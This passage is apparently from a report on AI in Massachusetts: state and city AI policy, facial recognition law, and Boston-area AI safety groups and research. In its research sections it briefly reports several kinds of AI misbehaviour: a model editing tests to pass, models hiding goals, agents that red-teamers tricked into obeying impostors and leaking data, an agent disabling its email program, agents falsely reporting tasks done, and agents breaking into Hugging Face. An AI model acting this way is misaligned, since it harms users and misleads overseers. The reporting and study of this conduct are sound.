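The administration is also a large AI customer. In February 2026 Healey announced that OpenAI would supply a ChatGPT-based assistant to nearly 40,000 executive branch employees. That figure counts everyone due to get access, whether or not they use the tool regularly. OpenAI won the contract through a competitive process, and the rollout began with the state's technology office. Massachusetts was the first state to deploy such an assistant across its whole executive branch, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *What it means that a state AI assistant will handle your data*. Government Technology reports that North Carolina and Pennsylvania had already run pilots.

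State employees can use the ChatGPT assistant to draft documents, summarise reports and do quick research. Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, told CBS News that it does "a slice of the job" and does not replace workers (*Massachusetts rolls out ChatGPT AI assistant for 40,000 government employees*). The state offers optional training.

The state's main protections concern where the data goes:

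- The assistant runs in a "walled-off" workspace, and neither prompts nor answers train OpenAI's public models.
- Employees may use it only for state business.
- Managers cannot read their employees' prompts, Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon. The state does keep logs, but officials may review them only through legal and administrative processes, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*.
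- The technology office is developing a separate workspace that complies with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. This suggests that the main workspace is not meant for protected medical records.

Before the state chose a supplier, BINJ's *Massachusetts Government To Procure A Chat-Based AI Assistant* (2025) reported critics' concerns about automating government tasks with unproven technology. After the launch, CommonWealth Beacon pointed out that the assistant would need sensitive data to be useful to many employees, such as medical histories for benefits workers and driving records for Registry of Motor Vehicles clerks.

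*State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) reports that advocates were still worried in October 2026, after a series of AI hacking incidents. State officials replied that residents' data was safe. The state's data does not train the public model, which is a reasonable answer to the fear that ChatGPT will learn someone's tax details and repeat them to a stranger. But that does not rule out a break-in at the state or its supplier, or stop an employee from relying on a wrong summary of someone's case. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The assistant's memory feature may also carry some details from one conversation to another, though the state's examples are harmless, such as a user's preferences.

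Residents may also encounter AI systems other than ChatGPT. A virtual assistant at the Registry of Motor Vehicles has answered more than 200,000 enquiries, and students from Northeastern and UMass Amherst have helped agencies build other tools. The Shoestring (2026) reports that an AI system may be listening when people phone the state about SNAP, the federal food aid programme. People who depend on food aid cannot easily go elsewhere, so clear notice that AI is in use and a way to reach a person matter more there than in most shops.

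### Boston's guidelines

Boston gave its staff rules for generative AI almost three years before the state's ChatGPT rollout. Santiago Garces, the city's chief information officer and later a co-chair of Healey's task force, issued *Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* in May 2023. They cover city agencies and departments other than the Boston Public Schools.

The guidelines encourage employees to experiment. Staff may use AI to draft memos and job descriptions, put official language into plain English, summarise documents, translate text or write code. In return, they have to follow some basic rules:

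- **Check the output.** Staff must review and fact-check everything the AI produces, especially if it will go to the public or inform a decision. They remain responsible for mistakes.
- **Disclose the use of AI.** Staff should say that they used AI and name the model and version. A credit line might say that ChatGPT drafted a text and a city employee edited it.
- **Protect private information.** Staff must not put sensitive or personal information into a prompt, because the company that runs the tool may be able to see or keep it.

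A housing officer replying to a tenant's complaint about mould could ask a chatbot for a plain-English explanation of the inspection process, check it against the city's rules and disclose the chatbot's help. Pasting in the tenant's letter, which includes the tenant's name, address and asthma diagnosis, would break the guidelines.

Boston relies on employees to keep private data out of AI tools, whereas the state has bought a tool that it considers safe for at least some private data. The state's approach makes AI more useful, but the consequences are worse if the protections fail. Boston said that formal policies would eventually replace its interim guidelines, but it is unclear whether they have.

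### City bans on facial recognition

Facial recognition is the one use of AI that several Massachusetts cities have banned outright for their own staff. The software turns a picture of a face into a set of measurements and looks for similar faces in a database. Police can use it to identify a suspect from a photo. It could also track people around a city if it were connected to a network of cameras.

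Somerville's council voted to ban city use of facial recognition on 27 June 2019, making Somerville the second US city to do so, after San Francisco. Brookline and Northampton followed that December, and Cambridge in January 2020. Boston's council passed its ban unanimously on 24 June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Supporters cited research showing that some face-analysis systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned people, especially women.

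Boston's ordinance bars city officials, including the police, from using facial recognition or asking someone else to use it for them. However, if another agency runs a search without being asked and passes on the result, Boston police may use that result to investigate a specific crime. The ban applies only to the city government, so it does not stop the State Police, federal agents or a shop from using the technology in Boston.

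### The 2020 police reform law

Later in 2020, legislators tried to extend strict limits on facial recognition to the whole state as part of a police reform bill. The bill's first version would have banned almost all government use of the technology. The Registry of Motor Vehicles could have kept using it to detect licence fraud, and police could have asked the Registry for a search if they had a warrant or faced an emergency.

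Governor Charlie Baker, Healey's predecessor, refused to sign that version and sent it back in December. He argued that facial recognition had helped solve serious crimes and that the bill would take away a useful tool. Legislators agreed to a weaker text, which Baker signed on 31 December 2020 as chapter 253 of the Acts of 2020. The facial recognition rules took effect in July 2021.

Suppose a detective has a security camera image of a man robbing a pharmacy and does not know who he is. Under the law, an ordinary search would go as follows:

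1. The detective asks a judge for a court order and sets out specific facts. These must give reasonable grounds to believe that the information would be "relevant and material" to an ongoing criminal investigation. The judge can also approve a search to reduce a substantial risk of harm.
2. With the order, the detective sends a written request to the Registry, the State Police or the FBI. A local police department may not simply run the image through an app of its own.
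3. The agency searches its database and returns any possible matches. The detective still has to investigate whether one of them is the robber.
4. Police document the search, including the reason for it, the database and the number of matches. These records go to the state's public safety office, which must publish annual figures on searches.

The court order is easier to get than a search warrant, which requires probable cause. The detective only has to show that identifying the man in the image would help the investigation, which is true of almost any clear picture of an unknown suspect. So the order probably does more to prevent casual or personal searches than to reduce searches in real investigations.

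Police can run a search without the order when they are identifying a dead person or responding to an emergency that involves a substantial risk of harm. In an emergency, they must keep the search narrow and record why it could not wait. The law also lets police unlock their own phones with their faces, use software that blurs faces in video, and receive evidence from an outside facial recognition search that they did not knowingly solicit.

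The annual figures show the public whether police are searching more often, but not how often a match is wrong. This is a serious gap because the main danger to an innocent person is that a detective trusts a wrong match.

The law also created a commission to study facial recognition. In March 2022, the commission recommended tighter rules, under which police would need a warrant based on probable cause for most searches and the State Police would handle searches for local departments. It also recommended telling defendants when police had used facial recognition in their cases, and banning its use to track people in public or guess their emotions. Legislators filed bills based on these recommendations, but none had become law by the end of 2024. The state law did not repeal the city bans, so police in Boston still face stricter rules than police in towns without a ban.

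### Holyoke's ban on AI data centres

In June 2026 Holyoke became the first Massachusetts community to ban AI data centres citywide, according to *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers* (Gelinas, 2026). Residents had spent weeks opposing a proposed 20-megawatt centre along the Connecticut River.

Holyoke is also home to MGHPCC, where the state is basing its own AI expansion. The ban targets new development, and MGHPCC has advantages that a commercial centre might lack. It is a nonprofit that serves universities, and AICR is to run on carbon-free power from the city's hydroelectric plant. But if the state needs a second building for its AI computers, it may have to look outside Holyoke or persuade the city to make an exception.

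## AI safety groups and research in Boston and Cambridge

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In Boston and Cambridge, most of this work takes place in university research groups and in student groups funded by private donors. The Future of Life Institute, one of the field's best-known organisations, also started there.

### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, including AI and biotechnology. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* lists them as Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist.

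The Future of Life Institute held its launch event at MIT on 24 May 2014. The actor Alan Alda chaired the panel, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The speakers that the Future of Life Institute (2014) listed included a geneticist and a Nobel-winning physicist, so the discussion was about technology in general more than AI.

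The institute turned to AI in January 2015, when it brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists at a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter linked to the conference called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for such research. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, using Musk's donation and money from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* describes this as the first peer-reviewed grant programme of its kind.

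The Future of Life Institute now has more than 35 full-time staff across the US and Europe. It lobbies the US government, the European Union and the United Nations, according to the EA Forum. Its clearest remaining tie to Cambridge is Tegmark, who is also faculty adviser to MIT's student safety group.

### The student groups at Harvard and MIT

Alexander Davies, then a Harvard undergraduate, started the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in spring 2022. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, a post from that year, describes the group's aim as encouraging undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety. The group had about 15 active members after three months. It has since renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) also began in 2022. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

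Most people join through an eight-week introductory course. After some self-paced reading on machine learning, MAIA's summer 2026 course covered these topics, as listed in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*:

1. Trends and timelines: how quickly AI is improving, and when it might match people at most tasks.
2. Outer alignment: what goes wrong when developers reward a model for something slightly different from what they want. A coding model rewarded for passing tests, for example, might learn to edit the tests.
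3. Inner alignment: how a model could learn the wrong goal even from a good reward, or hide its goal during training.
4. Threat models: bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, AI systems that seek power, and a gradual loss of human influence.
5. Control and oversight: how to limit the damage an untrusted model can do, and how to check work that people can't easily judge.
6. Interpretability and evaluations: how to study a model's internal workings, and how to test a model that may recognise that it is in a test.
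7. Governance and liability: tort law, export controls on China and rules on computing power.
8. Research and careers.

During term, about ten students meet with two facilitators in MAIA's office for two hours each week. MAIA provides dinner and assigns no homework. The course includes 16 hours of discussion in total, which is enough to follow many of the field's arguments but not to do original research.

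AISST runs a more technical version, in which students often read research papers and need some background in machine learning. It also runs a policy course for students from fields such as law and political science. The group has received more than 100 applications a semester for the technical course and accepted about half, according to AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. The team's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* gives similar figures for the policy course.

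Students who want to continue can apply for membership, which gives them a desk they can use at any hour, weekly research discussions and access to visiting researchers. MAIA also provides computing power. People from outside MIT can join if they live in the Boston area. Members can attend CAMBRIA, a bootcamp outside term time where they build and study neural networks. It requires only Python and basic linear algebra, and aims to teach students enough to replicate published papers, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*.

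Some members have done substantial research as undergraduates. Carson Ezell, an AISST member, was a first author of a 2024 paper arguing that outside auditors cannot judge an AI system properly if they can only send it prompts and read its answers. It recommended giving them access to a model's weights and information about its training. Legislators face the same question of access when they write rules for outside evaluators.

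MIT AI Alignment claims more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni, while its entry in MIT's student-group directory shows 127 members (MIT AI Alignment). The directory may leave out people from other universities, and the group doesn't define "active". The AI Safety Student Team (AISST) reported about 95 members in 2025 in its *AISST Membership Application*, compared with 35 when The Harvard Crimson wrote about it in March 2023.

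Counts of papers need similar care. *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) reports that members of the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) released more than 24 works on AI safety and governance in one summer. But the list includes three papers on MRI scanning, and several of the other authors were doctoral students or postdocs who could have done the same research without AISST. The total is better evidence that the group attracts capable researchers than that it trains them.

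### The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a "Model A" fiscal sponsor of both student groups, according to Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*. A Model A sponsor takes a project into its own legal entity, receives donations for it and is responsible for how the money is spent. CBAI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* calls CBAI the group's "parent organization".

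Most of CBAI's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy has published at least four grants to CBAI, including $1.17 million for running costs at AISST and MAIA. It gave a fifth grant of $612,470 for MAIA's operating costs and office. The five grants total about $2.8 million. CBAI spent $1.11 million in 2024, according to tax filings summarised by Grantable, so these grants alone would cover about two and a half years at that rate.

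CBAI also runs full-time research fellowships from an office in Harvard Square. The first, in summer 2025, took up to 15 people, as did the next, from February to April 2026, according to CBAI. For summer 2026, CBAI planned to take 30 fellows for nine weeks, with free housing for those from elsewhere. Each fellow would receive $10,000 and up to another $10,000 in computing credits, according to AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. These payments and credits could cost up to $600,000, more than half of what CBAI spent in 2024, before housing, meals and staff.

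Fellows get one or two hours a week with a mentor (Opportunity Desk, 2026) and help from CBAI's research managers. The mentors come from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and organisations such as the think tank RAND. Fellows can work on technical problems, such as interpretability, or on governance, such as standards for testing models.

The fellowship's early results look good, though they come from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) itself. In a job notice, *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, CBAI says the first cohort had papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and a spotlight paper at a workshop at NeurIPS, another leading conference. Some fellows joined Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, or Goodfire, an interpretability company. It is hard to know how much the fellowship contributed, because CBAI selects people who already look promising. Comparing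 fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help.

### MIT: what companies disclose about AI agents

MIT researchers helped lead *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed surveys of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files with little supervision. The survey covers what companies tell the public about these products. MIT hosts the index, and Stephen Casper of MIT was one of its two senior authors. The lead author, Leon Staufer, was at the University of Cambridge in England.

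The team started with 95 candidate agents and kept 30 that could act with some independence, were open to the public, and had either many users or a major company behind them. For each agent, they looked for 45 pieces of information in public sources, 1,350 in total. A second person checked each entry. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

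They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Safety information was missing most often, with 135 of 240 entries empty. The companies behind 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the team found no information on outside testing for 23 agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, because the team looked only at public information and did not test the agents themselves. But a customer choosing between agents can't see unpublished tests either. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require more.

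One of their case studies covers Breeze, which lets businesses build agents that can run automatically in the background. HubSpot, the Cambridge company that makes Breeze, had hired a firm to try to break into the system, but published neither the methods nor the results. The proposed frontier AI rules probably wouldn't change that, since HubSpot builds its agents on OpenAI's models.

### Harvard: how an AI-enabled attack might happen

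Casper also led a study at the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026). It examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to the first major terrorist attack carried out with AI's help. A pre-mortem starts by imagining that a disaster has happened and works backwards to its causes. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

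The researchers define a major attack using almost the same casualty and damage thresholds as Chapter 93M. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he took them from existing frontier AI laws. He expects the attack to involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. That forecast is hard to get wrong because it excludes only closed models with good safeguards, but it does suggest where to look first.

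A pre-mortem also depends on someone thinking of the right disaster. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to predict future risks only from past ones. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard professor of government, and Ezell is the former AISST undergraduate who wrote about audits. They propose having some people generate and refine scenarios while others estimate each one's likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. This could help with dangers that companies don't yet test for, but estimates for events that have never happened would still be rough.

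### Northeastern: what agents do when people try to break them

David Bau's research group at Northeastern University in Boston studied AI agents by letting people attack them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a language model has its own email account, a lasting memory and control of a computer. The first author, Natalie Shapira, was also at Northeastern, and researchers from Harvard, MIT and Tufts took part.

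The team set up six agents on isolated virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents by email and on the chat platform Discord, and tried tricks such as impersonating an agent's owner.

The researchers describe eleven cases in which things went wrong. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to each other. One agent was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they had not.

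In five other cases, the agents resisted attempts to misuse them, for example by refusing to help forge an email. The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not run the same test many times. The agent software also had bugs, and newer models may behave differently. Because an attacker needs to succeed only once, the result is still useful to anyone who plans to give an agent access to real accounts.

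Bau's group also helps other researchers study the inner workings of models. Most universities cannot afford to run the largest open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NDIF, a shared service that keeps such models running. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, such as changing one of a model's internal signals to see how its answer changes. The service runs the experiment remotely and returns the result. Researchers could do similar work on the state-funded computers in Holyoke, but with NDIF they don't have to set up each model themselves.

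### Criticism of the groups

CBAI depends on one donor, Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, both student groups could lose their offices and much of their budget at the same time. CBAI had $1.36 million in assets at the end of 2024, a little more than a year's spending, which would give it some time to find other donors. MAIA names its funder openly but still depends on it.

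Critics have also objected to the field's focus on extreme risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that its letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm AI was already doing, such as exploiting workers and reinforcing discrimination. Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

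The same criticism partly fits the student groups. MAIA describes itself as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI", and *Our Mission*, by the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), also centres on catastrophic risks. MAIA's weekly topics would not prepare a student to investigate a lender like Earnest. That focus is reasonable for a small group with a specific purpose, as long as nobody treats its course as an introduction to all of AI policy. Some other students share the worry about extinction. Two AISST leaders surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

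A third concern is that the groups train people who go on to work for the companies whose products they worry about. MAIA lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the places where members and alumni have worked, alongside nonprofits and the federal government's AI testing centre. Boaz Barak, who teaches Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety*, has also worked at OpenAI, and the course's autumn 2026 schedule included a question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

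Davies and his deputy, Max Nadeau, told The Harvard Crimson in 2023 that progress on understanding AI and making it reliable had lagged behind progress on making it powerful. On that view, it makes sense to send safety researchers to the companies, where they can study unreleased models and fix problems before release. But a company can also use their work to sell more powerful systems sooner. MAIA's list includes employers but not numbers or job titles, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

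MAIA, AISST and CBAI do not appear to have taken a public position on the state's frontier AI bill, though some of their members may have spoken to legislators privately. The groups could have taken a position as charities, because federal law allows charities to do a limited amount of lobbying.
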